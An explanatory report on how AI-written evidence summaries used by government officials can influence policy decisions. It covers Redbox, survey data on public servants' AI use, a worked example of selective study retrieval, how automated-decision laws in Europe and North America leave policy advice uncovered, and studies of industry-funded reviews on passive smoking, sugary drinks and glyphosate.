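# How AI-Written Research Summaries and Policy Advice Influence Decisions

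## How research reaches a decision-maker, and where AI now does the work

Ministers rarely read research studies themselves. Officials find, judge and condense the studies, then turn them into a few options for the minister to choose from. Officials now use large language models (LLMs) for parts of this work. An LLM is an AI system, trained on text, that writes, summarises and answers questions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs.

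An LLM can affect what a government does without deciding anything. Upstream influence is an effect on a decision through the evidence, options or wording that reach the person who decides. Most rules on AI in government are instead decision-level controls, which are rules or checks that apply when someone decides about a person, a firm or a case. One example is a right to have a human reconsider a refused benefit claim. Suppose an official asks a chatbot to summarise the research on benefit sanctions, and a minister tightens the sanctions after reading the summary. Most of those rules would not apply because the chatbot has not decided anyone's claim, although statutes differ on what counts as a decision.

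Evidence synthesis is the work of finding, selecting, appraising and combining existing studies to answer a question. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *How can evidence best inform policy?* uses the term for work ranging from a full systematic review to evidence gathered quickly in an emergency. In a systematic review, researchers set the method in advance and report it in full. Much advice to ministers is closer to the quick kind of synthesis than to a systematic review.

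### One question, from commission to decision

In April 2022 the UK Ministry of Justice told prison staff in England and Wales to stop calling prisoners "residents". Government sources said softer terms had damaged public confidence in the justice system. Gilbert (2026), who used to run data science in Downing Street and was in government at the time, objects in *How AI can transform policymaking* that nobody had established whether the public had a view. Gilbert adds that the people who made the decision had presumably not read sixty years of research on labelling offenders.

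Someone would first have had to frame the question. The ministry could ask whether the word "resident" lowers public confidence, which leads to opinion polls, or whether it lowers reoffending, which leads to criminology. According to *Making decisions in government*, the Institute for Government's guide for new ministers, a minister states an aim and officials work up options, so officials often choose the exact research question. The minister can always ask for more advice, but that guards against bad framing only if the minister notices what the officials left out.

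Next the official searches for studies, choosing where to look, which words to use and when to stop. The results depend on the search terms. "Labelling" brings up Howard Becker's sociology of the 1960s, while "desistance" brings up Shadd Maruna's 2001 work, which found that people who stop offending come to see themselves as something other than convicts. According to *Better results for less money*, from the British charity the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, the team behind a good systematic review publishes a protocol (a written plan) before it starts and opens its data and decisions to reanalysis, so outsiders can check the search. An official with two days to write a briefing rarely has a protocol, and colleagues who read the briefing learn only about the studies the search found.

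Then the official decides which studies count. Gilbert found no clean causal study showing that the word "resident" reduces reoffending, so a rule that admits only causal studies would leave nothing to report. A looser rule would admit the finding that perceived stigma predicts reoffending after release. Either rule is defensible, but an official who chooses the rule after seeing the results can use it to choose the conclusion. Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews of health research, has standards that guard against this. Its *Setting eligibility criteria* requires reviewers to define in advance which studies qualify. Its *Selecting studies to include in the review (C39-C42)* requires at least two people to apply the criteria independently, and the team to agree beforehand how to handle disagreements.

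One source can support opposite conclusions, depending on which results are extracted. In 2014 the same ministry handed low- and medium-risk probation cases to private companies on payment-by-results contracts. Gilbert reports that the share of offenders who reoffended then fell slightly, while the number of reoffences per reoffender rose by 22%. An official who copied down only one of these figures could report either a modest success or a failure. In full systematic reviews, best practice is for two people to extract the figures separately.

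Weighing the studies means deciding how far to trust each one and what they show together. Review teams, again working in pairs, rate each study's risk of bias, and they sometimes combine the results statistically in a meta-analysis. Reviewers would find mixed evidence on labelling. Gilbert reports uneven support for the classic claim that calling someone a criminal makes them one, but good support for the narrower claim that labels change how other people treat the person. Inside a department, economists, statisticians and scientists do this check before the paper reaches the minister.

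The research must then fit on a few pages. British officials advise ministers through a "submission", which *Submissions of authority* (Greenway, 2017) describes as typically a three-page note with annexes. The evidence usually goes in the annexes, and Greenway, a former civil servant, adds that no minister ever reads every word of them. Officials may add further layers of summary. David Davis, Brexit secretary from 2016 to 2018, complained to the Institute for Government of receiving a document of five or ten pages with a two-page summary on top, then a one-page summary, then a handwritten note from the private secretary. He called this "information control". Whoever writes the top sheet chooses which caveats to keep, and the writer of the layer below is best placed to notice any that were left out.

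The submission also presents options, their risks and a recommendation, and the government checks this part most heavily. Greenway lists the press office, finance, analysts, special advisers and the department's most senior official among the people who may have to clear it. Senior officials and then ministers typically question how the author reached the conclusion, according to the Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*. The UK government's *Sending an options assessment to the Regulatory Policy Committee for scrutiny* describes how an outside committee rates whether the evidence and analysis for new regulation are fit for purpose. The UK government's *The Civil Service code* requires officials to "accurately present the options and facts" and not to ignore inconvenient ones. Everyday standards can be looser. In guidance released in 2011, the Department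 for Work and Pensions (DWP) asked for a recommendation that has evidence behind it "or at least refers to it".

Finally the minister decides, sometimes within a day. Tracey Crouch, a junior minister from 2015 to 2018, recalled a conversation in the morning, a recommendation in the afternoon and a decision by the evening. An official may also make the decision. Romeo (2026), in *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*, cites a 1943 Court of Appeal case which established that British law does not distinguish between officials' decisions and ministers'.

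So the government's checks come late. Colleagues and ministers argue about the options and the recommendation, but probably few of them repeat the search or recheck which studies were selected, as careful systematic reviewers do. Still, it is fair to compare LLMs with how government actually works. Gilbert has more than once watched four men in Downing Street make policy overnight over pizza and beer. An LLM that finds any research at all could be an improvement on that.

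### What officials use AI for

Redbox, a chatbot that the British government built for its own staff, shows where LLMs entered the chain from research to decision-maker. According to the official record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in April 2025, officials used Redbox to summarise documents, group ideas into themes, redraft text and sift large volumes of material that nobody had time to read. It did not search the internet. The Institute for Government reports that in a live demonstration at a 2024 civil service event, Redbox analysed a document on problems with the National Grid and summarised ideas for improvement from a report by the energy regulator.

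In its record on Redbox, DSIT wrote under the heading on decision-making that there was "no decision making process integration through Redbox". In the same record, it listed as a benefit that the tool helped users find information, "thereby aiding in decision-making and policy development". Both statements can be true, because Redbox shaped what officials knew when they wrote advice without deciding any cases itself. DSIT left users to write the prompts and check the answers.

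That arrangement depends on users checking the output, but people tend to accept what a machine produces without enough scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* draws on Medaglia (2025) to distinguish two forms of this bias in policy evaluation. Evaluators may accept an AI finding over local knowledge that contradicts it, or they may never look for problems and alternatives because they assume the system is right. The Institute for Government argues, by contrast, that humans also make mistakes and that checking an LLM's draft is like checking another official's. The comparison is weakest for trade-offs. A minister can ask an official why a paper favours cost over fairness, but the official can't give a reason if that preference came from an LLM's first draft and they never noticed it.

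People still make choices when more of the analysis is automated, but those choices can be harder to see. Leam (2026), *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, describes research in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle analysed the same 63 United Nations documents on AI in four ways. Five experts read them by hand. A statistical model that looks for words that occur together produced 14 rough topics and no quotations. A customised GPT-4, with analysts working alongside it, produced 713 coded passages, from which the researchers built 12 themes. A script that sent each document to the model separately produced 473 codes and 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers cut to nine using merging criteria they wrote themselves. All four methods covered the same core areas, such as human rights and security, but a minister who received the nine themes would not know that there had been 57, or who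 had merged them.

### How many officials use it, and what they ask

Public servants' use of AI has grown quickly, though surveys differ on how many use it. *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30% of the public managers surveyed by the European Commission's research centre in early 2024 used ChatGPT or similar tools at work, and another 44% planned to. Gallup found that 17% of US public-sector employees used AI in the second quarter of 2023, 28% a year later and 43% in the last quarter of 2025, when 21% used it frequently. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) gives a higher figure from a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. Google sponsored that survey, which included enthusiastic adopters such as Singapore, Saudi Arabia and India. Only 18% of respondents thought governments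 were using AI effectively.

*People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026) reports that 27% of respondents to Britain's civil service survey of autumn 2025, which had 343,961 responses, said AI saved them at least an hour a week. Only about 7% of the civil service does policy work, according to JRF's *Definitions, digital and distance*, so this average mostly describes other jobs. The results for policy-heavy departments are a better guide to policy work. The share was 57% at DSIT and at least 50% at the Treasury, compared with 6.5% at the Scottish courts service. However, none of these figures isolates the people who write advice, and because they measure time saved, they exclude officials who use a chatbot to summarise evidence but save less than an hour a week.

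Better counts exist for particular tools. *Building better government*, from the British government's AI incubator, reports that Redbox had over 6,000 users, 150,000 chats and 1.3 million messages. The incubator retired Redbox in 2025 because departments could by then use commercial products such as Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. Its Parlex tool, which searches parliamentary debates, questions and committee hearings to help officials prepare ministers and refine policy, has over 700 active users. The same team built Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations into themes. AI is less established in specialised evidence work, and the OECD's *Policy evaluation* describes most uses of AI to evaluate policies as still experimental.

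Official counts also miss what staff do on their own accounts. Drawing on 31 interviews in eight European administrations during 2025, Mikalef and colleagues describe employees who switch between approved and outside tools depending on which is more convenient. They call this "shadow use", and note that public servants often use AI to revise reports and polish policy proposals without formal approval. Some governments restrict how staff may use AI. Irish departments said in August 2026 that civil servants may use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to members of parliament or the media (Hosford, 2026, *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs or the media*).

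Very little is known about what officials ask AI chatbots. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often uses them for one to two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot loose ideas, asks for a structure and two or three additions, reflects, and repeats this four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, requested the prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had used no AI chatbots as minister. In Britain, the magazine *New Scientist* did obtain the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. The seven questions included which podcasts to appear on and why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected broader requests as "vexatious". DSIT stated that Redbox kept what users entered for 30 days and that not even administrators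 could read it. This protects sensitive documents, but it also makes it unlikely that anyone will learn how many of the 1.3 million messages asked for evidence on a policy.

### Twelve studies, nine of them found

When Kyle asks about small businesses, he is asking for evidence, and the answer depends on which studies the system finds. The choice of studies can matter a lot even when the system makes no mistake that a reader could see, as an invented example shows.

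Suppose twelve independent, equally good studies bear on a policy, six in favour and six against. Each favourable study doubles a reader's odds that the policy works, and each opposing study halves them. A reader who starts at even odds and sees all twelve ends where they began, at 50%.

Now an AI assistant does the search. It finds 90% of the favourable studies and 60% of the opposing ones, so on average the reader sees 5.4 in favour and 3.6 against. The surplus is 1.8 studies, and the odds become

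2^(5.4 − 3.6) = 2^1.8 ≈ 3.5 to 1,

which is a probability of about 78%. No single search returns 5.4 studies, of course. One that returned five against four would give odds of 2 to 1, and one that returned six against three would give 8 to 1.

Every citation is real and every summary is accurate. An official who opened all nine or so sources and compared them with the summary line by line would find nothing to correct, because the error lies in the studies that are absent. Changing the numbers shows what drives it:

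| Studies on each side | Favourable found | Opposing found | Seen on average | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90% | 60% | 5.4 against 3.6 | 3.5 to 1 | 78% |
| 6 | 90% | 80% | 5.4 against 4.8 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 6 | 60% | 60% | 3.6 against 3.6 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 12 | 90% | 60% | 10.8 against 7.2 | 12 to 1 | 92% |

When an assistant finds 90% of one kind of study and 60% of the other, a larger literature makes the reader more confident and more wrong. A less thorough assistant that misses both kinds equally leaves the reader at the right answer. This example assumes that the reader treats the search as complete. A reader who suspected a gap would change their view less, and one who knew the two rates could correct the bias exactly, since 5.4 divided by 0.9 and 3.6 divided by 0.6 both give six. In practice nobody knows the rates for a given question, and the ones used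 here are made up. Human searchers also find one kind of study more often than the other.

A second person who searches separately would find some of the missing studies. Cochrane wants two people to select studies for much the same reason. The second search helps only if it differs from the first. If both officials ask the same assistant in similar words, they will tend to miss the same studies, and their agreement will look like confirmation. AlgorithmWatch raises this worry about whole departments, where many officials prompting chatbots in the same way may create an apparent consensus.

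## Laws on automated decisions and the advice they leave out

Suppose an official asks a chatbot to summarize the research on whether a disability benefit discourages people from working, without giving it any claimant's name or file. The summary includes most of the studies that found an effect but misses several that found none. The official pastes it into a submission to the minister, who cuts the benefit by a tenth for everyone who receives it.

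The main rules on automated decisions in Europe and North America would probably not apply to that summary, mostly because it contains nothing about any particular person. It matters less that a human made the decision, because several of the rules apply even when a human has the last word.

| Rule | What triggers it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | A decision about a person "based solely on automated processing" | Applies since 2018 |
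| EU AI Act, Annex III | An AI system meant for a listed use, such as judging who is eligible for a benefit | Duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| Memo M-25-21 from the US budget office | AI output that is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects | Issued in April 2025; agencies had a year to apply its safeguards |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A system that makes, or helps officials make, an administrative decision about a client | Applies since 2019 |
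| Colorado's SB 26-189 | A tool that "materially influence[s]" a consequential decision about a consumer | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | A tool with "significant influence" on a decision-making process with public effect | Mandatory for central government since 2024, as policy rather than statute |

### When a score counts as a decision

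Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. The right has exceptions, such as explicit consent, but people covered by an exception can usually still ask for a human to step in. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from a London barristers' chambers, describes the word "solely" as a long-standing concern. On a literal reading, a company could escape Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer produced.

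In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a person known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA would not tell OQ how it weighted the data, which it considered a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

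An analysis on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) gives two grounds for the ruling. The first was the factual finding that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The second was a gap in protection. The lender had made the decision but did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score, and SCHUFA said it had made no decision itself. If the score had not counted as a decision, nobody would have been both able and obliged to explain it to OQ.

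Both grounds seem to fit the benefit cut. A minister with an afternoon to decide may rely on a summary as heavily as a bank relies on a score. There is a similar gap too, since the minister can't explain what the chatbot left out and the company behind the chatbot has no duty to. But SCHUFA used OQ's data to make a prediction about OQ, whereas the chatbot summarised studies. Article 22 covers decisions about individuals based on their personal data, so the SCHUFA argument would help only if the chatbot had, for instance, read one claimant's file and predicted whether that person would find work.

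Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as "solely" automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. A minister who reads a submission and picks an option would easily count as meaningfully involved.

### Judges' research is on the EU's list

The EU AI Act classifies an AI system as "high-risk" if its provider, usually the company that developed it, intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The list covers specific uses in eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight, where human oversight means that a person can check, correct or reject the system's output. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, treat the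 list as exhaustive, and policy advice is not on it.

The nearest entry covers systems that public authorities use to judge people's eligibility for essential benefits or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. The summary probably falls outside this entry, although a lawyer could argue that a minister who cuts a benefit by a tenth does "reduce" it. The Commission's examples concern particular applicants, such as people who claim unemployment benefit or are waiting for social housing. The provider's intended use also matters, so a general-purpose chatbot does not become high-risk merely because an official asks it about benefits.

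Human involvement matters much less here than under Article 22. According to the European Commission, a provider can't take a system off the list simply by requiring a person to review its output. But the provider can claim an exemption under Article 6(3) on any of four grounds, one of which covers preparatory work that comes before an assessment and has very little effect on its outcome. The provider judges for itself whether the exemption applies.

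The Commission wants providers to read the exemption narrowly. The exemption never covers profiling, which is automated processing that evaluates a person's characteristics or behaviour. A provider also can't qualify by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts whose joint output influences the decision. A tool counts as preparatory only if it supplies general input, such as references to the relevant law, and doesn't recommend an outcome in the case.

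In the draft's examples on benefits, a chatbot that tells a case handler an applicant's age is exempt, but one that answers legal questions about the applicant's claim is high-risk because its answers materially influence the result. Software that summarises medical reports is also exempt, even when the case handler bases the decision on the summary, as long as the case handler also reviews the relevant information in the reports.

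This last exemption is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's view that software labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" does not qualify as narrowly procedural, because this involves a value judgement. A summary also involves judging what is useful, since it leaves things out. The safeguard is that the case handler opens the reports. That is realistic for a medical file, which has a fixed number of pages, but it would not have helped in the invented example of twelve studies, where the error lay in what the search had missed. If the EU added policy advice to Annex III, a plain literature summary might still be exempt as preparatory work, but a draft submission that recommended an option probably would not be.

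The EU's list of high-risk systems includes one kind of research assistance, which is a system that its provider intends to help judges research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to a case. The Commission's draft leaves out simple retrieval, such as searching for judgments by keyword. Software is likely to be high-risk if it picks precedents to suit the facts of a case, identifies and summarises the relevant legal points, or draws legal reasoning from several sources. The distinction is narrow, because the draft also exempts a case-law database that summarises its own search results.

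The chatbot did something similar for the official, but with studies instead of precedents. A tool that helps a judge decide one claimant's appeal can therefore be high-risk, while a tool that helps a minister set the rate for every claimant is not. Annex III also lists systems meant to influence how people vote. The Commission says these include chatbots that political actors build to persuade voters to support a policy, but Annex III has no entry for chatbots that advise the minister who writes the policy.

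The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. For systems already in use by then, public authorities and their suppliers have until 2 August 2030, unless they significantly change the design sooner. Providers that claim the exemption must still register their systems in an EU database, but they no longer have to include a short summary of their reasons in the public entry. They must still write an assessment and show it to national authorities on request.

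### Looser tests in North America

The American memo comes closest to covering the benefit summary. M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget sent to federal agencies in April 2025, defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on, among other things, access to critical government services. The decision or action must affect an individual or an organisation, but the AI output need not be about them. If a cabinet secretary had cut the benefit after reading the summary and little else, the summary would arguably qualify. The agency would then have to test the tool, assess its impact, monitor it and train its users.

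The agency makes the initial judgement, and it could nearly always reply that the summary was not the principal basis for the decision because the secretary also had cost estimates, legal advice and a campaign promise to consider. The memo also requires agencies to offer affected people a way to appeal where appropriate, which suggests that it was written mostly with individual cases in mind.

Canada's directive covers systems that have less influence on a decision. It defines an automated decision system as technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of human decision-makers, and a good literature summary assists that judgement. But the directive applies to administrative decisions about a client, meaning a person or business dealing with the government. An official who used AI to recommend ending one person's payments would have to follow it, but a minister who lowered the payment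 rate for everyone would not be deciding about a client.

Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 with a "substantial factor" test. AI output met the test if it helped someone make a consequential decision about a consumer and could change the result. This is close to the definition of upstream influence, except that it is limited to decisions about a consumer. The state repealed the law in May 2026, before it took effect. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026), the replacement focuses on tools that process personal data and produce outputs such as predictions and recommendations, and it covers decisions about essential government services.

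The new law would give people information and other rights when an automated tool affects an adverse outcome. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, quotes a definition covering any decision that materially reduces a consumer's access to a service. A benefit cut could arguably meet that definition, but the summary would still fall outside the law because the chatbot processed no personal data.

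In December 2026, neither Colorado law is in force. The law firm Skadden reports that the replacement law's start on 1 January 2027 depends on the state's attorney general finishing the necessary rules. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) adds that a pending court challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it.

### Britain's transparency standard stops short of policy

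Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) requires departments to publish a record of each tool in its scope, in the same format as the record on Redbox. Under the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), a tool has significant influence if it "meaningfully assists" a decision-making process. One sign of public effect is an impact on who is eligible for a programme or receives it. A chatbot that helped a minister cut a benefit seems to meet both tests, so the standard appears at first to cover the benefit summary.

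According to a note later in the policy, the government intends the requirement to cover "specific operational decisions about individuals, organisations or groups", not analytical models that support broad policy-making. The Aqua Book, the government's guidance on checking such models, normally covers those. A chatbot's literature summary is not obviously an analytical model, so it may fall outside both the requirement and the Aqua Book.

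The policy's examples clarify its scope better than its definitions do. A model that forecasts demand for a public service is out of scope. So is a civil servant's ad hoc use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise a meeting, and a summary of research would probably be treated the same way. But a tool that summarises the public's replies to a consultation is in scope, even though its summary may only "later inform policy or legislation". The UK government treats this tool as interacting with the public because the tool is the first to analyse what people sent in. The ATRS therefore covers upstream influence when members of the public wrote the evidence, but probably not when researchers did.

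Some advisory bodies are outside the policy's scope altogether. The policy covers all departments, but it covers other public bodies only if they provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public. It lists the National Infrastructure Commission, which advised the government on roads, railways and energy, as one of the likely exclusions.

The UK government's wording is not consistent. Its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* refers to tools with a "direct or indirect public effect", and a summary that leads to a benefit cut has at least an indirect effect. Departments can also publish records voluntarily, which may be why Redbox has one, since DSIT declared that the tool had no part in any decision-making process. Outsiders can learn from a record that a tool exists and roughly how officials use it, but nobody has to show that a particular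 summary was right.

### Should these rules cover advice?

The best argument for applying these laws narrowly is that their remedies are designed for individuals. A refused claimant can correct a wrong date of birth, demand an explanation or ask for a human to look again. These remedies don't suit a literature summary used to set a benefit rate, because it isn't about any one claimant. If every recipient could contest the summary, thousands of people would end up arguing about labour economics with case handlers who can't change the rate.

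Advice is also hard to define. Before a submission reaches the minister, an official might use a chatbot to find a study, shorten a paragraph and fix a table. Publishing a record of every such exchange would be absurd. The European Commission likewise says the list in Annex III is short partly to spare most AI systems unnecessary burdens. But the EU did manage to single out judges' research, though the distinction is a fine one, and Britain singled out consultations. The difficulty of defining advice is a good argument against regulating every prompt, but a much weaker one against regulating tools that a department builds or buys to review evidence.

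Defenders of narrow triggers can also point out that ministers answer to parliament and to voters. Opposition politicians, charities and academics will attack the evidence for a large benefit cut, which is probably better protection than any compliance form. A claimant whom an algorithm wrongly refuses usually has no one to do this for them. But this protection works best for decisions that make the news, and it requires critics to know what evidence the minister saw. A minister also can't answer for missing studies that nobody in the department knew about.

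The first argument against the present triggers is about scale. A wrong refusal harms one household, which may have a right to an explanation, while a wrong summary can lower the income of everyone on the benefit, and none of them has a right to know that AI was involved. The gap that worried the court in SCHUFA is wider for summaries, because the person who made the decision may not know there is anything to explain.

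The case for giving individuals new rights over policy advice looks weak, and disclosure is considerably easier to justify. Departments could publish which tools they use to search for and summarise research, as they already must for consultation tools. This would take little effort and give critics a starting point, though it would not show whether any given summary was accurate.

### Older duties that still apply

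Some broader duties apply to advice, and two of them are in the AI Act. The first concerns staff's AI literacy. It has applied since February 2025 to organisations that use AI, including a ministry whose officials only use a chatbot for briefings. Organisations originally had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but in July 2026 the European Union softened the duty to taking measures that support it. The second has applied since August 2026 and requires anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest to label it, unless a human reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. A ministry might therefore need to label the benefit summary if it published it, but would not need to label the copy in the minister's papers.

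Governments also have older duties that apply however officials prepare a decision. The EU's institutions must state the reasons for their legal acts. American agencies must explain the rules they make, and courts can strike down a rule if the evidence does not support it. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but since a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, ministers have had to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide. Under the Equality Act 2010, they must also consider how a decision would affect disabled people, among others.

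The Court of Appeal applied that equality duty to a human-written summary in 2013. The government had consulted on closing the Independent Living Fund, which helped severely disabled people pay for the care they needed to live at home. Many respondents warned that closure would put their independence at risk. The judges found that the papers given to the minister had not adequately conveyed those warnings, and they quashed the decision to close the fund. Ministers decided again in 2014, with fuller advice, and closed the fund the following year.

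A court would treat an AI-written summary like any other in such a case. But the claimants in 2013 could compare a fixed set of responses with the minister's papers. Someone challenging the benefit cut would have a much harder task, particularly if every study in the summary is real. They would first have to find the missing studies and then persuade a court that a reasonable official would have found them too.

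Records and freedom of information laws can help with that search. The US Federal Records Act requires agencies to adequately document their policies and decisions, and Britain's Public Records Act 1958 requires departments to select and preserve records of lasting value. A submission to a minister plainly counts as a record, but it is less clear whether an AI prompt is worth keeping.

Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers any information that a department holds, which is how *New Scientist* obtained Peter Kyle's prompts. Departments can withhold material about the formulation of policy if the public interest favours secrecy. Once the minister has decided, that exemption no longer covers statistics used as background to the decision, but it can still cover much of the other advice. Departments can only release material they still have, so under Redbox's 30-day limit, a charity that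 asked for the prompts two months after a benefit cut would probably have been too late.

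## Passive smoking and glyphosate: reviews written for an interested party

Companies were influencing the evidence behind government decisions long before officials had chatbots, partly by paying for literature reviews. People read a review so that they don't have to read the studies, so someone who trusts a biased review is unlikely to notice the bias.

In the 1980s and 1990s, governments were deciding whether to restrict smoking in workplaces and other public places, but reviews of the research disagreed about whether passive smoking was harmful. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California studied why in *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (1998). They searched two medical databases and a collection of symposium proceedings, and found 106 reviews in English published from 1980 to 1995.

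Two trained assessors independently rated the quality of each review, following a written protocol. They did not know who had written the reviews or what Barnes and Bero expected to find. The assessors and one of the researchers also classified each review's conclusion. Barnes and Bero then counted a review as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they knew that an author had taken money from the industry or taken part in activities it sponsored.

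| Authors | Concluded "not harmful" | Did not | Share "not harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco industry ties | 29 | 2 | 94% |
| No known ties | 10 | 65 | 13% |

Of the 106 reviews, 39 (37%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Barnes and Bero controlled for each review's quality, topic and year, and for whether it was peer reviewed. Industry ties were the only factor that predicted a "not harmful" conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4 (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5).

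The British Medical Journal's news report on the study, *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, described this as "88 times more likely", which overstates the difference. The odds of reaching the industry's preferred conclusion were 29 to 2 for reviews by affiliated authors and 10 to 65 for the others, a ratio of about 94, which is close to the adjusted figure. But the share of reviews reaching that conclusion was only about seven times as high, at 94% against 13%. The estimate is also imprecise, because only two affiliated reviews reached a different conclusion.

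The result on quality is probably the most worrying for an official, because choosing the best-conducted review, or one from a peer-reviewed journal, would not have given much protection. Knowing who had paid for a review would have helped, but three quarters of the reviews did not disclose their funding, according to the British Medical Journal.

Barnes and Bero could not tell whether tobacco companies' money changed reviewers' minds or whether the companies hired people who already doubted the harm. The effect on a minister's reading would be much the same, since the doubters would still have published more reviews than they would have without the money.

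### Similar evidence, opposite conclusions

In 1986 the *British Journal of Cancer* published an argument between researchers who roughly agreed on the numbers. The statistician P. N. Lee and colleagues had pooled the published studies and estimated that passive smoking raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by about 30%, while Julian Peto and Richard Doll thought the increase might be between 20% and 50%. Yet in *Passive smoking*, Lee (1986) defended the conclusion that any effect on the major smoking-related diseases was "at most small, and may not exist at all". In *Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply*, Peto and Doll (1986) held that passive smoking must be assumed to cause some lung cancers.

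They differed partly over how much to trust the 30%. Peto and Doll pointed out that bias could exaggerate or understate the harm, whereas Lee and colleagues had mentioned only biases that would exaggerate it. For example, smokers who claim never to have smoked make passive smoking look more dangerous than it is, while people whom researchers count as unexposed but who breathe smoke at work make it look safer.

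The choice of question matters too. Lee later wrote a book on passive smoking and mortality. Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, complained that the book did not reveal Lee's consultancy for the tobacco industry, and noted that it left out respiratory disease in children, one of two areas where the evidence was considered conclusive. A book about deaths can reasonably leave out childhood illness, but it would be a poor guide for a minister considering a ban on smoking in cars with children.

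Reviewers' conclusions can depend heavily on which studies they include, as research on sugary drinks shows. Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues (2013), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias*, compared 17 systematic reviews of whether these drinks cause weight gain. A 2011 review with ties to Coca-Cola and PepsiCo included only randomised trials, 12 of them, and found the evidence inconclusive. A 2010 review without industry ties included 56 observational studies and no trials, and concluded that all lines of evidence indicated harm. Trials are better at establishing cause, but few last long enough to show much weight gain.

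The reviews' different rules did not explain every difference between them. One industry-funded review omitted a trial that an earlier review had included, but two reviews without conflicts of interest also missed studies available at the time.

Reviewers can also differ in how they word the result. Two of the reviews, from 2006 and 2008, each covered 15 cross-sectional studies, 10 that followed people over time and 5 trials, and neither had industry ties. The 2006 review concluded that there was enough evidence for public health strategies to discourage sugary drinks, while the 2008 review suggested larger and longer trials. An official would probably recommend acting after reading only the first, but waiting after reading only the second.

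Reviewers without industry ties also disagree with one another, but industry ties still predicted which side a review took. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues counted 18 conclusions, because one review reached different ones for adults and children. Five of the six conclusions from reviews with industry ties said the evidence did not establish a link, compared with two of the other twelve. The rate was five times as high, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 19. The researchers concede that they did not test which side was right, and that academics without industry money have prejudices too.

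Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2016), in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, found a better test in artificially sweetened drinks. Sweetener companies want research to show that diet drinks don't cause weight gain, while sugar companies would benefit if it showed that they do. All four reviews funded by the sweetener industry reached favourable conclusions, and all four funded by competitors reached unfavourable ones. Prejudice among independent academics can't explain that split, though eight reviews is a small number.

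Standard quality ratings would not have set the sponsored reviews apart from the others. Mandrioli and colleagues rated three of the four sweetener-funded reviews as having a high risk of bias, but also three of the four funded by competitors and 20 of the remaining 23. Five reviews, all with authors who had ties to the food industry, reported unfavourable or mixed results but drew a favourable conclusion. Readers could have caught this by reading the results sections closely, but not from the conclusions alone.

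For more than three years, the abstract of this study wrongly gave the share of favourable conclusions among authors without conflicts as four in nine. *Correction* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2020) gives the correct figure as one in nine, compared with 18 of 22 for authors with conflicts.

### The glyphosate review

In April 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a long review of the weedkiller Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate. The named authors, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". According to an essay by Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes in Undark (2025), an employee of Monsanto, which developed Roundup, wanted the review to become "the" reference on the product's safety.

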